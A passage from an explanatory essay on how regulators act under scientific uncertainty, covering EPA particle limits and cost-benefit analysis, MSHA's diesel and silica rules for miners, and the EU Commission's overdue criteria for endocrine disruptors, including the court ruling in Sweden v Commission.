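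The EPA had issued the rule under a general power to manage its internal affairs. A federal judge in Montana found that the rule went beyond internal procedure, and on 1 February 2021, at the new administration's request, he vacated (cancelled) it. He ruled on the EPA's legal authority and did not decide whether the policy was good science.

In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that applied a similar idea to the whole government. It calls for science that is reproducible and transparent, with uncertainty openly disclosed, and directs agencies to publish the data and models behind influential findings, within the limits of the law. Few researchers would object to those aims, but the order's effect depends largely on who decides that a study falls short of them. The order puts a senior appointee in each agency in charge of handling alleged violations.

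### From 12 micrograms to 9

The EPA tightened the annual particle limit to 12 micrograms in 2012, kept it there in 2020, and lowered it to 9 in 2024. The D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) explains how two heads of the agency drew such different conclusions from the same kind of studies.

In 2020 the EPA's scientific advisers disagreed about whether to keep the legal limit of 12 micrograms, and those who wanted to keep it cited "substantial uncertainty" about deaths. The administrator averaged the mean pollution levels from the main American studies that relied on air monitors. The result was 13.5 micrograms, and since the limit was already lower, he kept it. His successor set the limit just below 9.3, the lowest average level in any key American study that had found harm. He also had newer studies, and this time all the advisers wanted a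 stricter limit, with the majority favouring 8 to 10 micrograms and the minority 10 to 11. One adviser who had favoured 12 in the earlier review now considered it inadequate.

Neither method proves that a particular number is right. The U.S. Supreme Court has described fine particles as a pollutant that does some harm at any concentration above zero, so the administrator has to decide how much risk to allow, and one who stresses uncertainty will tend to allow more.

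Industry groups and a coalition of states sued over the 2024 limit of 9 micrograms. After Trump returned to office, the EPA asked the judges to suspend the case and said it would write a replacement rule. In November 2025 it instead asked them to vacate the limit, which would have removed it without the public comment and reasoned explanation required when the agency reopens a rule itself. The EPA now argued that it had lacked authority to revise the limit without first completing a "thorough review" of the science, and that it should have considered the cost, but neither argument was that 9 micrograms was the wrong limit for health.

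On 26 June 2026 the court denied both the challengers' petitions and the agency's own request. It held that the law requires a thorough review every five years but lets the EPA revise a limit sooner without one. It also followed the Supreme Court's 2001 ruling that the act doesn't allow the agency to consider cost when it sets these limits. The industry groups had also argued that the evidence supported a limit of 10 rather than 9. The judges accepted that the record might support other numbers, but said their task was to check whether the administrator had explained his choice reasonably, and they found that he had.

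The ruling left the limit in place, but the EPA still has to designate the areas that fail to meet it. Until it does, no state has to prepare a plan to bring those areas into compliance. In *Quick Takes*, the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program says it expects the ruling to increase pressure on the EPA to make the designations.

### Counting tons but not lives

The EPA may weigh costs against benefits in many other clean-air rules, and for years most of the benefits came from reducing fine particles, even in rules aimed at other pollutants. To put a dollar value on these benefits, the agency estimated how much a rule would clean the air people breathe, how many early deaths that would prevent, and how much the lower risk was worth. A lobbyist at the law firm Bracewell (2026) told The New York Times that business groups had long complained that these benefits weighed too heavily in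 rules on pollutants such as mercury.

In its January 2026 economic analysis for a rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) said it would keep counting tons of pollution but would no longer put a money value on the effects of fine particles or ozone. It said earlier analyses had given the public "a false sense of precision" by printing single figures where the science supported only ranges. It also criticised the shortcut of multiplying each ton by a national average value, because the harm from a ton depends on where people live and on the local weather and chemistry. The agency also argued that as the air has become cleaner, more of the estimated benefit comes from low concentrations, where the effects are less certain.

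The criticism of the shortcut is reasonable, since the method was only meant for screening. But an agency that distrusts a single figure can publish a range, as the EPA did for costs in the same document. It did not know how many companies would choose a certain type of large turbine, so it assumed two to four in each five-year period and reported net savings of $33.8 million to $87.0 million. It gave no figure for the benefits, so a reader comparing the two columns could easily assume they were zero. According to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, the agency had estimated the health benefits of its stricter 2024 proposal at up to $670 million.

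The EPA accepts that fine particles are a hazard but doubts the size of the harm. The same analysis links them to premature death, stroke and lung cancer. The agency promises to resume valuing the benefits once it is "confident enough in the modeling", but it names no test the modelling must pass. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a point-by-point response by economists, calls the agency's arguments unsupported and inconsistent with its own guidelines. According to an internal email quoted in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), the new language applies to everything the air office proposes, including the repeal of greenhouse gas limits for power plants.

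The EPA is also considering whether to treat exposures below the legal limit separately from those above it. If it counted only the benefits of reducing exposures above the limit, a looser limit would shrink the benefits the agency could count for every later rule. When the EPA published this idea, it was still asking the D.C. Circuit to throw out the 9-microgram limit.

### Diesel exhaust in the mines

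Underground miners breathe far more diesel soot than anyone outdoors. *Weight of the Evidence or Wait for the Evidence?* (Monforton, 2006) describes the fight over exposure in American metal, salt, limestone and similar mines, where about 18,000 people then worked at some 200 sites. Monforton worked at the Labor Department while its mine safety agency was preparing the rule on diesel exposure, so her account is partly an insider's, though she cites court orders and agency records for most of the events below.

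In 1988, NIOSH advised treating diesel exhaust as a potential carcinogen. From 1992 it worked with the National Cancer Institute on a plan to study miners' deaths, because miners' exposure was high and researchers could reconstruct it reasonably well. A coalition of mine operators known as MARG sued to stop the study before it started. It argued that the outside scientists reviewing the plan amounted to a federal advisory committee, which the government had not set up properly. NIOSH moved the review to an existing official board, and MARG then challenged the board. An appeals court rejected most of the claims but found that NIOSH had filed the board's charter with the wrong committee of the House of Representatives.

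Because of that clerical mistake, a district judge ordered NIOSH in March 2000 to send the study's data and all its drafts to the correct committee "for review and approval" before publication. The appeals court found this excessive because it would have let politicians block the results. The judge's revised order of June 2001 required the researchers to give material to the committee 90 days before releasing it to anyone else.

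In 1998 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) proposed a limit on diesel soot. Industry representatives, including MARG's, told the agency to wait for the study that MARG was fighting in court. MSHA refused, because its statute, like OSHA's, requires it to act on the "best available evidence". It had reviewed 47 studies, and 41 showed some association between diesel exhaust and lung cancer. It estimated that exposure at the average level in the mines it had surveyed, 808 micrograms of carbon per cubic metre, would cause between 83 and 800 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers over a working lifetime.

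Even the lowest estimate was 83 times the risk that Justice Stevens had given as an example of a significant risk in the benzene case, although the estimates varied tenfold and a good study of miners could be expected to narrow that range. In January 2001 MSHA issued a rule that set an interim limit of 400 micrograms from July 2002 and a final limit of 160 from January 2006. It estimated that the rule would cost the average mine $128,000 a year, less than 1% of revenue.

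The operators challenged the rule as infeasible, and under the new Bush administration MSHA delayed enforcement and reopened the rule. At least one of their complaints improved it. MSHA's *Diesel Particulate Matter Exposure of Underground Metal and Nonmetal Miners* (2005) replaced total carbon with elemental carbon as the measure for the interim limit, which the agency considered more accurate. Meanwhile, some mines had shown they could do much better than the rule required. A salt mine in Kansas cut its levels from as much as 700 micrograms to between 40 and 80 by switching to soy-based fuel.

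In November 2003, the researchers on the unfinished study showed progress slides at a public meeting and marked the data as incomplete. MARG then sent MSHA a consultant's report that took the slides' preliminary count of 231 lung cancer deaths, divided it by 2,365 miners, and compared the result with selected percentages for white men in the United States and Wyoming. The report had no information on exposure, but MARG said it showed no excess of lung cancer. MSHA reopened its record for 45 days to take comments on the report. Monforton points out that the study's researchers, who were best able to answer, could not have done so in time because the court order made them wait 90 days.

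In September 2005 MSHA proposed to postpone the final limit to 2011. The rule it adopted the next year phased the limit in and set 20 May 2008 as the date for 160 micrograms, more than two years later than planned. MSHA's official reasons were mostly about feasibility, so it is hard to say how much doubt about cancer contributed to the delay. Coal mine operators did not challenge their separate 2001 diesel rule in court, and they worked with the miners' union to carry it out.

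### What the miners' study found

The government researchers published their results in March 2012. They had studied 12,315 workers at eight mines, and lung cancer had killed 26% more of them than population death rates would predict. A second analysis, which took smoking into account, compared 198 miners who had died of lung cancer with 562 who had not. The most heavily exposed miners had about three times the risk of the least exposed. A few months later the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed diesel exhaust as carcinogenic to humans, mainly because of this study, according to *The hidden impact of a healthy-worker effect* (Möhner, 2016).

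The study's first analysis of the cohort showed no clear rise in lung cancer with exposure. The rise appeared once the researchers allowed for whether someone had worked underground or only on the surface. Morfeld (2012), in *Diesel exhaust in miners study*, stressed how much the result depended on that step. The sceptical review *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust* cites an analysis planned in advance, in which a large increase in cumulative exposure multiplied the risk by 1.03. It contrasts this with a later analysis that left out the highest exposures and workers with short service, and gave 4.06. Choosing an analysis after seeing the data can create a false pattern, but surface workers had more lung cancer than expected despite breathing little exhaust, so combining them with underground workers could have hidden a real effect. A Health Effects Institute panel reviewed the study and its critics'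 arguments and judged in 2015 that the results were good enough for estimating risks.

One later calculation estimated that breathing 0.8 micrograms of diesel soot per cubic metre of air over a lifetime would cause 2.1 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 people. *Radon-induced lung cancer deaths may be overestimated* calls this figure strikingly high. The estimate is for the general public and, like the benzene estimates, is extrapolated from much heavier exposures.

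### Openness, privacy and delay

The case for letting outsiders examine the data is strong. Krewski's team found errors in the records and a statistical problem in the Cancer Society study that its authors had not dealt with, and it needed individual records to find them. Authors have an interest in defending their own work, and national limits deserve an independent check.

Removing names from the files does not fully protect participants. A record that gives someone's town, age, and date and cause of death may identify that person to anyone with access to old obituaries, especially in a place as small as Portage. If participants in one study lose their privacy, people may refuse to join later studies. The 1997 arrangement avoided most of these risks by bringing the analysts to the data under a confidentiality agreement. But the institute chose the analysts, so critics it had not chosen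 had to trust the team's account of what the records contained. A similar arrangement might suit AI developers, who hold much of the evidence about their own systems.

MARG's lawsuits had little to do with replication. A reanalysis starts from a finished study and can confirm or contradict its findings, but MARG tried to stop the study from starting. Two congressmen whose statements it filed in court also asked for the power to approve drafts. That power would have let a committee suppress an unwelcome result, and it isn't needed to check a study's calculations.

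It also matters whether the rule applies while the research continues. The particle limit remained law while Krewski's team worked. If MSHA had agreed in 2001 to wait for the miners' study, it would have waited eleven years, and epidemiologists were still arguing over the results in 2016.

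## Hormone-disrupting chemicals in the EU: a legal deadline missed

Legislators can write a deadline into a law to stop an agency from always waiting for the next study, but the agency may still miss it. In 2012 the European Union set such a deadline in a regulation on biocides, which are products such as disinfectants and wood preservatives that kill or control harmful organisms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had until 13 December 2013 to adopt scientific criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. It adopted them in September 2017, more than twenty months after a court ruled the delay unlawful.

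### A ban that needed a definition

Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that can interfere with hormones such as oestrogen, testosterone and thyroid hormone. In *Scientists Critical of EU's Draft Chemical Regulation Policy Have Industry Ties*, Horel and Bienkowski give as examples bisphenol A in hard plastics and food can linings, phthalates in fragrances and vinyl, and some pesticides and flame retardants. They describe the effects on human health as uncertain, but many animal studies and some human ones have linked these chemicals to reproductive problems, cancers and other diseases.

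The World Health Organization defines an endocrine disruptor as a chemical that causes an adverse effect by altering the hormone system. Changing a hormone level is not enough, since the body's own hormone levels change throughout the day. A substance that poisons the liver and upsets hormones as a result would not qualify either.

EU law usually regulates chemicals by risk, which depends on both the harm a substance can do and how much of it people are exposed to. For endocrine disruptors in biocides and pesticides, as for carcinogens, the legislature chose a stricter approach. Once officials identify an active substance as an endocrine disruptor, they must in principle refuse to approve it, with narrow exceptions such as negligible exposure for pesticides. The definition of an endocrine disruptor therefore determines which products leave the market.

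The legislature left it to the Commission to define endocrine disruptors in a delegated act, a measure that fills in the details of a law. According to Inserm, the French national institute for medical research, the parts of the pesticide and biocide laws on these chemicals could not be applied after 2013 because the criteria for identifying them were missing. Delays in technical standards later caused a similar problem for the EU's AI Act.

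### June 2013

The Commission's environment department was in charge of the criteria and had commissioned a review of the science to base them on. *A critique of the European Commission Document* (Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2012) called the review anecdotal and said it did not properly weigh the evidence. A separate advisory group had 43 members from the authorities of 19 member states, environmental groups and an industry-funded scientific association. It accepted the WHO definition in its 2013 report.

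On 7 June 2013 the chemical company Bayer wrote to the Secretariat-General, which coordinates the Commission's departments, asking for an impact assessment (a study of the costs and benefits of different policy options). Bayer's *Notwendigkeit für Impact Assessment* (2013) cited British and Irish studies of what would happen if farmers lost the widely used triazole fungicides. Productivity would fall by 20% or more, and yield losses could approach 40% in wet years. About 80% of the fungicide products sold in the EU, by market value, might disappear. Bayer also argued that the Commission's own guidelines required an assessment for any proposal with significant impacts.

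The email contains almost nothing about whether the fungicides harm anyone. Its argument is about cost and procedure, and it has some merit, because a small change in the definition could remove a large part of the market. But the estimates were based on the assumption that the criteria would cover all of these fungicides, and they included only the losses to farming, not any health benefits.

Eleven days later, toxicologists and other scientists wrote to Anne Glover, chief scientific adviser to the Commission's president. They complained that the Commission had not consulted its scientific committees and had ignored parts of the European Food Safety Authority's advice. On 20 June Glover (2013) asked the environment department why it was moving from assessing risk to assessing hazard, whether laboratory tests on cells were enough to condemn a substance, and whether anyone had assessed the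 impact.

The Commission's secretary-general, Catherine Day, sent a note on "next steps" to the environment and health departments on 2 July. *Opinions from the scientific community*, published by the anti-pesticide campaign group PAN Europe, says that she halted work on the criteria that month and requested an impact assessment. The Commission's stated reasons were that Europe would be the first to regulate such chemicals, that several industries would be affected, and that scientists and regulators still had "diverging views" on many points.

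These events took less than four weeks, but their order does not prove that one caused the next. Glover later denied any role in the delay, as the Food Packaging Forum reported. In *A Toxic Affair*, an investigation with the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, Horel blames the chemical and pesticide lobbies, with Bayer and BASF at the forefront, but also says they had allies inside the Commission and among the member states.

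### The editors and their critics

Between July and September 2013, 14 scientific journals printed the same editorial, *Scientifically unfounded precaution drives European Commission's recommendations on EDC regulation* (Dietrich, von Aulock and colleagues, 2013), signed by 18 toxicology and pharmacology editors. It accused the Commission of "virtually complete ignorance" of the principles of their field. Forty-one scientists replied in August with *Science and policy on endocrine disrupters must not be mixed* (Bergman, Andersson and colleagues, 2013), calling the editorial inaccurate and saying that it confused scientific questions with political ones.

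They disagreed most sharply about thresholds, the doses below which chemicals do no harm. Toxicologists usually assume that a chemical has a threshold unless it damages DNA. The editors argued that the hormone system exists to keep the body in balance, so it can correct a small disturbance, and only a dose that overwhelms it does damage. They cited five papers in support and complained that the Commission was relying on four others. Three of the five had Rhomberg or Christopher Borgert as lead author, and both had also written the critique of the Commission's review.

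Bergman and colleagues answered that hormones also direct development before birth. If a chemical blocks male hormones at the wrong moment in pregnancy, the resulting malformation is permanent, and the body cannot correct it by rebalancing its hormones. A dose that an adult can tolerate might therefore harm a fetus. Some researchers also believed that bisphenol A and similar chemicals could harm developing animals at low doses while having no effect, or a different one, at high doses. If so, tests that started at high doses and worked downwards could miss the harm, but researchers had not agreed on how much this pattern mattered for setting limits.

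Both sides relied on the same statistical fact, that no experiment can prove the absence of an effect. If a chemical harms none of 50 animals, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 6%. The editors argued that it was therefore unreasonable to presume that animal results apply to humans until someone proves otherwise. Bergman and colleagues replied that, for the same reason, no experiment can demonstrate a threshold. They claimed only that the existence of thresholds was still an open question, not that they had disproved it. This position is more modest than the editors' claim that the evidence "clearly demonstrates" a threshold, and it seems easier to defend.

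On human relevance, the reply cited an international framework under which animal results are presumed to apply to people unless there is evidence of a relevant biological difference, such as humans breaking the chemical down in another way. Nobody therefore has to prove a universal negative. The framework's lead author, Alan Boobis, had signed the June letter to Glover, although the letter did not include this objection.

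The editors' case was stronger on potency, which is how little of a chemical it takes to produce an effect. They wanted both identification and regulation to take potency into account, and the letter to Glover cited the food safety authority's support for assessing each substance together with people's exposure to it. A ban on a very weak disruptor that hardly anyone encounters could cost a great deal and protect nobody. But whether a chemical disrupts hormones is a separate question from how much of it is needed to do so, and a weak chemical can matter if people take in a lot of it. Bergman and colleagues argued that scientists should identify the hazard and leave the response to politicians. The legislature had already chosen its response for biocides and pesticides.

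The editors also accused the Commission of planning to regulate chemicals based on cell tests or computer models alone. But they quoted the draft as requiring "the demonstration of an adverse effect" and convincing evidence of a plausible link to hormones, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation. They did not cite the leaked draft they were attacking, so most readers could not check their account of it. Bergman and colleagues found no presumption against thresholds in the advisory group's published report.

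Much of this argument had little bearing on the overdue criteria. As Horel and Bienkowski explain, whether a safe threshold existed mattered chiefly for REACH, the EU's general law on industrial chemicals. If nobody could establish a safe level for a chemical, REACH would require companies to show that its benefits outweighed its risks or that it had no substitute. The biocides regulation required only a way to identify endocrine disruptors, and scientists were closer to agreement on that. The Société Française d'Endocrinologie's *Researchers provide guidance on criteria to identify Endocrine Disruptors* (April 2016) reported that seven researchers had found little controversy over the definition.

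### Who paid the editors

On 23 September 2013, Horel and Bienkowski reported in Environmental Health News that 17 of the 18 editors had past or current ties to industry. They also found industry ties for at least 40 of the 71 signatories to the letter to Glover. The lead author, Daniel Dietrich, had advised an organisation funded by chemical, pesticide and oil companies. Bas Blaauboer had received $529,370 in research funding from the European chemical industry's trade association, and Wolfgang Dekant had signed 18 consultancy contracts in five years. Dekant resigned from a Commission scientific committee the following month.

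The editorial disclosed none of this. Dietrich said disclosure was unnecessary because the editorial was an opinion piece and did not present data about a particular chemical. That is a weak defence of a text written to influence a pending decision, since readers had little besides the editors' standing by which to judge it. All the editors who answered the reporters denied that industry had influenced them, and Dekant said researchers could no longer work without money from every available source.

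The critics had interests too, but different ones. They declared no competing interests but disclosed that the Commission and UN bodies had invited several of them to write reports on the subject. One critic, Andreas Kortenkamp, was partly defending his own work, as lead author of the Commission's disputed review. The article disclosed that the founder of Environmental Health News had signed a second reply to the editorial.

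None of the published documents shows that the editors privately believed something different from what they wrote, as some tobacco executives did, so it is safer to say that industry used their doubt than that it manufactured it. The European Crop Protection Association, the pesticide makers' lobby, publicly backed the letter to Glover. *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values*, a later analysis of the dispute, questions whether scientists can separate science from policy as cleanly as Bergman and colleagues wanted. It recommends that scientists be open about how interests and values may affect their reasoning, which the editorial did badly.

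### Sweden goes to court

Sweden complained in October 2013 that the Commission had not put forward a draft act, even though it had already drawn up criteria. The Commission replied in February 2014 that it intended to carry out an impact assessment and a public consultation. In May it said the work was continuing. CHEManager (2015), a chemical industry trade publication, reported that the environment commissioner, Janez Potočnik, cited the complexity of the issue, the evolving science and the differing views among scientists.

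Sweden sued the Commission on 4 July 2014. France, Denmark, the Netherlands, Finland, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, joined the case on Sweden's side. The Commission argued that the deadline was only a target. Parliament and the Council, which had written the deadline, told the court that they disagreed.

The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, ruled for Sweden on 16 December 2015. Its *Judgment in Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2015) found that the Commission had a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation" to adopt the criteria by the date in the regulation. The legislature had never changed that date, and the Commission had never asked it to.

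The court considered scientific criticism of the draft criteria irrelevant to that obligation. Nothing in the regulation made the deadline depend on agreement among scientists, so the court did not have to decide whether the editors were right about thresholds. It also considered the possible effects on trade irrelevant. The legislature had already weighed the free movement of biocides against the protection of health and the environment, and the Commission could not revisit that choice while carrying out the law.

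The impact assessment did not excuse the Commission's missed deadline. An assessment might have helped the Commission choose between possible criteria, but the biocides regulation did not require one, and even if it had, the Commission would still have had to meet the deadline.

### After the judgment

Sweden had asked only for a declaration that the Commission had broken the law, and the court granted it. This was not enough to enforce the deadline, since the court imposed no fine, set no new date and did not specify what the criteria should contain. The Council of the European Union's *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016) explains that the EU treaties left the Commission to take "the necessary measures" itself.

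The Commission continued the impact assessment. Sweden's environment minister, Åsa Romson, wrote that she was disappointed by this and by the lack of a clear timetable, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *Sweden disappointed by European Commission’s reaction to EDC court ruling*. The pressure may still have had some effect. Minutes in the Commission's *11th Meeting of the Impact Assessment (IA) Steering Group* (2016) record that "influences from other EU Institutions" had led to a more ambitious timetable, with draft criteria due before the end of June 2016.

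The Commission published its draft and the impact assessment that June, and both industry and health groups criticised the result. It then revised the text, and ClientEarth, an environmental law group, counts four versions from June 2016 on in *Disrupted Criteria*. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/2100* finally set the criteria for biocides on 4 September 2017. The criteria are based on the WHO definition, which the Commission's own advisory group had accepted in 2013, and officials apply them by weighing all the relevant evidence.

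The criteria were adopted three years, eight months and 22 days late. They took effect on 7 December 2017 and applied from 7 June 2018, almost four and a half years after the deadline for adopting them. Measuring from that deadline to the date they applied slightly overstates the delay, because criteria adopted on time would also have needed a transition period. With the same nine-month transition, they would have applied from September 2014. Nearly half of the delay in adopting them came after the judgment.

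## Silica dust: delay when the harm is no longer disputed

Unlike the European Commission, the American mine operators who challenged a 2024 limit on silica dust could not point to toxicologists who disagreed with one another, and the main mining trade association said it supported a stricter limit. But by mid-November 2026, two and a half years after issuing the rule, the government had still not begun to enforce it.

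### What silica does to the lungs

Crystalline silica, usually as quartz, is a mineral in sand, sandstone and many other rocks. In an interview with Frazier (2026), *As black lung surges in Appalachia, Trump administration halts enforcement*, the reporter Howard Berkes explains that drilling or cutting the rock releases particles fine enough to travel deep into the lungs, which cannot expel them and keep building scar tissue around them. The Register-Herald's *MSHA proposes new silica dust rule* lists silicosis, emphysema, lung cancer and kidney disease among the diseases that MSHA, the mine safety agency, attributes to the dust. Miners who breathe silica mixed with coal dust can develop black lung, which is incurable and usually fatal in its advanced form.

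Many Americans learned of the danger in the early 1930s. About 3,000 men spent 18 months drilling a tunnel through sandstone at Hawks Nest, West Virginia, and more than 750 of them died from the dust, according to KFF Health News' *Black Lung Disease Remains a Threat, but Federal Officials Delay Effort*. The Labor Department began studying silica that decade. In 1974, federal health experts recommended a silica limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, but coal mine regulators kept concentrating on coal dust, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After decades of delays and broken promises, coal miners hail rule* (2023).

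Silica then became a bigger problem in coal mines. Companies had exhausted the thickest seams in Appalachia and turned to thin ones embedded in rock, so their machines now grind up quartz along with the coal. Silica dust is about 20 times as toxic as coal dust.

OSHA, which regulates most workplaces other than mines, adopted the 50-microgram limit in 2016. Industry groups did dispute the hazard then. They argued that silica caused no disease below a certain level of exposure, and that OSHA only needed to enforce its older, looser limits because silicosis deaths had fallen steeply under them since the 1960s. In December 2017 the D.C. Circuit held that OSHA had shown a significant risk, as the benzene case required, and rejected the industry's other objections. By the time MSHA proposed the same limit for mines, a federal court had already heard the main scientific arguments against it.

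### Ten days in April 2025

The mining rule first appeared on the Labor Department's regulatory agenda in 1998. MSHA proposed it in July 2023 and issued it on 18 April 2024. It set a silica limit of 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift. The old limit was 100 for metal and nonmetal mines, a category that includes quarries and gravel pits. Coal mines had no separate silica limit, but the older dust rules effectively allowed roughly 100 there too. MSHA's *Final Rule* (2024) took effect on 17 June 2024 and set compliance dates of 14 April 2025 for coal mines and 8 April 2026 for all others.

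The National Stone, Sand & Gravel Association asked the Eighth Circuit federal appeals court for an emergency stay of the silica rule less than two weeks before the coal deadline. Safety+Health's *Appeals court grants temporary stay of MSHA silica final rule* dates the request to 2 April and the court's temporary order to 4 April. On 11 April the court suspended the compliance deadlines until it had finished reviewing the rule.

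Between those two orders, on 8 April, MSHA itself announced that it would not enforce the rule in coal mines until August. *MSHA delays enforcement of silica rule for coal mines*, a note by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that the agency justified the delay by citing another federal department's dismantling of NIOSH, the research institute that had recommended the limit. The administration was therefore using its own cuts to NIOSH as grounds for postponing the rule, without questioning any of the institute's findings about silica.

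The pause made little practical difference because the court's order also blocked enforcement. Bridgeford and Krivokuca (2025), in *Clarification that Court Ordered Stay Prevents Enforcement of the Silica Standard*, told National Mining Association members that the pause would expire on 18 August but that inspectors still could not enforce the rule. They added that MSHA headquarters had confirmed that day that it had "no current enforcement plans".

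In November 2025 the agency told the court that it would reconsider parts of the rule. In April 2026 it indefinitely postponed the remaining changes for metal and nonmetal mines, two days before they were due. MSHA's *Lowering Miners' Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica and Improving Respiratory Protection* (2026) calls this a "ministerial" step over which the agency had no discretion. Bradley (2026), in *Delay Of Silica Rule Amendments, Pending Judicial Review*, also reads the notice as a formality that follows from the stay.

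The notice is accurate as far as it goes, but the agency had some influence over the stay. The Trump administration did not oppose it, according to NPR's *Black lung rates in Appalachia are high as the 1970s* (2026). WKMS's *High rates of black lung disease have coal miner advocates demanding action* (2026) reports that MSHA later asked the court to keep the stay in place while the agency wrote a replacement rule, and that the judges granted two more months on 10 August 2026. The stay was meant to last until the judges had reviewed the rule, but that review was now on hold while the agency changed the rule. As a result, the rule had been suspended for 19 months without a ruling on whether it was lawful.

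### What the operators argued

The operators' objections concerned feasibility, cost and legal authority. The stone and gravel association told the court that MSHA "lacks evidence that operators can feasibly comply" with the new limit, that the agency had no authority to demand such extensive medical monitoring, and that the rule would cause companies severe and irreparable harm. ARTBA's *More time needed to weigh in on silica standards* reports that a road builders' association testified in 2023 that several members considered the proposal unworkable without more time. The association also wanted construction work at mine sites to fall under OSHA's rule, which its members already followed. Both rules set the same limit, so this request was about which agency should regulate its members.

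The National Mining Association, which represents coal companies among others, accepted the lower limit but challenged how MSHA would enforce it. Its main complaint was about respirators. Operators must control dust with ventilation and water sprays, and the association wanted respirators to count as a supplement when those measures fail, so that miners could keep working. It also wanted operators to be allowed to rotate miners out of the dustiest jobs.

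As the association points out, other industries do use masks in this way, but federal mining law is stricter and requires the air itself to be "sufficiently free of respirable dust" for a miner to work a whole career without getting black lung. Miners told NPR that masks clog, get too hot and make it hard to talk in a noisy and dangerous place. MSHA concluded in 2024 that even helmets that blow filtered air across the face were not a permanent solution. If the risk rises in proportion to the total dose, rotating two miners through a dusty job halves the risk to each but leaves the expected number of sick miners about the same. Small mines may also have too few workers to rotate.

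The feasibility argument is harder to judge. The association cites government data showing that coal companies met the existing silica limit 97% of the time in 2025. The Appalachian Citizens' Law Center, which represents miners, analysed MSHA's samples from the first half of 2026 and found silica above the new limit in 17% of the mines sampled. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they use different limits and only the second counts mines. Still, if inspectors found no reading over the new limit of 50 micrograms in the other 83%, most mines can probably meet it at least some of the time. It is less clear that the dustiest mines can meet it on every shift, and the operators' demand for evidence is most reasonable on this point.

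### The proposal of November 2026

MSHA released its proposed replacement on 10 November 2026. It keeps the limit of 50 micrograms and the "action level" of 25, above which operators have extra duties. It would change how violations of the limit are detected and what happens after one is found.

Under the 2024 rule, MSHA could fine a company based on the company's own dust samples. The proposal would allow fines based only on samples that MSHA inspectors take. Barab (2026), in *MSHA Silica Proposal*, notes that inspectors generally visit a mine two to four times a year. Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA and a sharp critic of the proposal, concludes that MSHA would rarely penalise high exposures.

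The inspector's reading would also have to exceed the limit by 21%, which puts the real threshold for a fine at about 60 micrograms. The statistical argument for this margin is that dust samplers are imprecise, so a reading of 52 could come from air that contained 48. But air containing 60 micrograms could also produce a reading of 50. The margin protects operators from unjust fines but lets some real violations go unpunished. Radmacher (2026), in *Trump-Vance admin’s proposed silica dust rule decimates black lung protections*, a press release for the campaign group Appalachian Voices, complains that the margin is more generous than what the industry had requested.

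Operators would have to test only "as frequently as necessary" in their own judgement, instead of on a fixed schedule. MSHA's reason is that operators have 40 years of experience with monitoring, according to NPR's *Laws limiting coal miners' exposure to toxic dust are in danger* (2026). Berkes responds in the same piece that this experience did not prevent thousands of cases of disease. New miners outside the coal industry could decline the initial medical examination, which doctors later use as a baseline when deciding whether work caused an illness.

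WKYU's *Federal mine regulators move to loosen a major black lung safety rule* reports that the proposal would save operators $28.7 million a year, over 90% of it outside coal. Grist's *As black lung disease surges, the Trump administration proposes ‘deregulatory’ protections* puts the coal companies' share at $2.43 million. Quarries and other mines would therefore get most of the savings, although the epidemic that prompted public concern is among coal miners.

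The proposal also exempts mines that dig absorbent clays for products such as cat litter. The hazard from these clays is still in question. OSHA left their processing out of its 2016 rule because of evidence that their quartz, which is very old and partly coated with clay, might be less toxic than freshly broken quartz. The Sorptive Minerals Institute, which represents the companies, had challenged the mining rule in court.

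Some specialists who want a tighter limit have doubts about the 2024 rule too. Emily Sarver, a mining expert at Virginia Tech, told Grist that its sampling scheme relied on too many laboratories, and that she would rather see the new proposal go forward than wait years longer. Chris Williamson, who ran MSHA when it issued the rule, told KFF Health News that federal law forbids the agency to weaken existing protections. If a court agreed, the replacement could face a long lawsuit of its own.

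MSHA published the proposal in the Federal Register on 12 November, scheduled a hearing for 15 December and set 11 January 2027 as the last day for comments. In the meantime, inspectors enforce the old standards.

### One veteran miner in three

Three months before the proposal, NIOSH researchers published new figures on black lung in the American Journal of Respiratory and Critical Care Medicine. Over five years they had X-rayed 280 working coal miners in Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia who had spent at least 25 years underground. Ninety-one of them, or 32.5%, had the disease. The rate had been 7% at its lowest point, in 1999, and 20.6% in 2018. It was last this high in 1978.

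The sample is small. If it were random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 38%, and even 27% is well above the 2018 figure. The miners may not be typical, because those who already felt short of breath might have been more willing to have an X-ray, which would raise the measured rate. But the study covered only people still working, so it left out those who had become too ill to continue.

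The National Mining Association responded that the cases came from "historic exposures" and did not reflect present conditions. Manufacturers of benzidine had said much the same about bladder cancer in 1973. The first half of the association's reply is correct, because black lung takes years to develop and an X-ray taken in 2024 reveals little about the air miners breathed that year. For the same reason, X-rays cannot show that current conditions are safe. A regulator who wanted proof from X-rays would have to wait until roughly the 2040s. Dust samples provide evidence much sooner, and the law center's analysis suggests that some miners are still breathing more silica dust than the new limit allows.

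This reply is the closest the industry came to disputing the hazard in the mining case, and it concerned the size of the present risk. The challengers' main arguments do not depend on how many miners silica kills, so "manufactured uncertainty" is a poor description of the delay since 2024. It may fit the preceding half-century better. The Los Angeles Times attributes the inaction after 1974 partly to "denials and lobbying" by coal and other industries, although proving that the companies manufactured uncertainty would require evidence of what they privately believed. An industry can also exaggerate costs. The NIOSH study did not address costs, and it did not lead MSHA to restore the 2024 enforcement rules.

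### What a year of delay costs

MSHA estimated that the 2024 rule would prevent more than 1,000 deaths and 3,700 illnesses over miners' lifetimes. If we assume a period of 60 years, to cover a 45-year career and 15 years of retirement, the rule would prevent an average of about 17 deaths a year.

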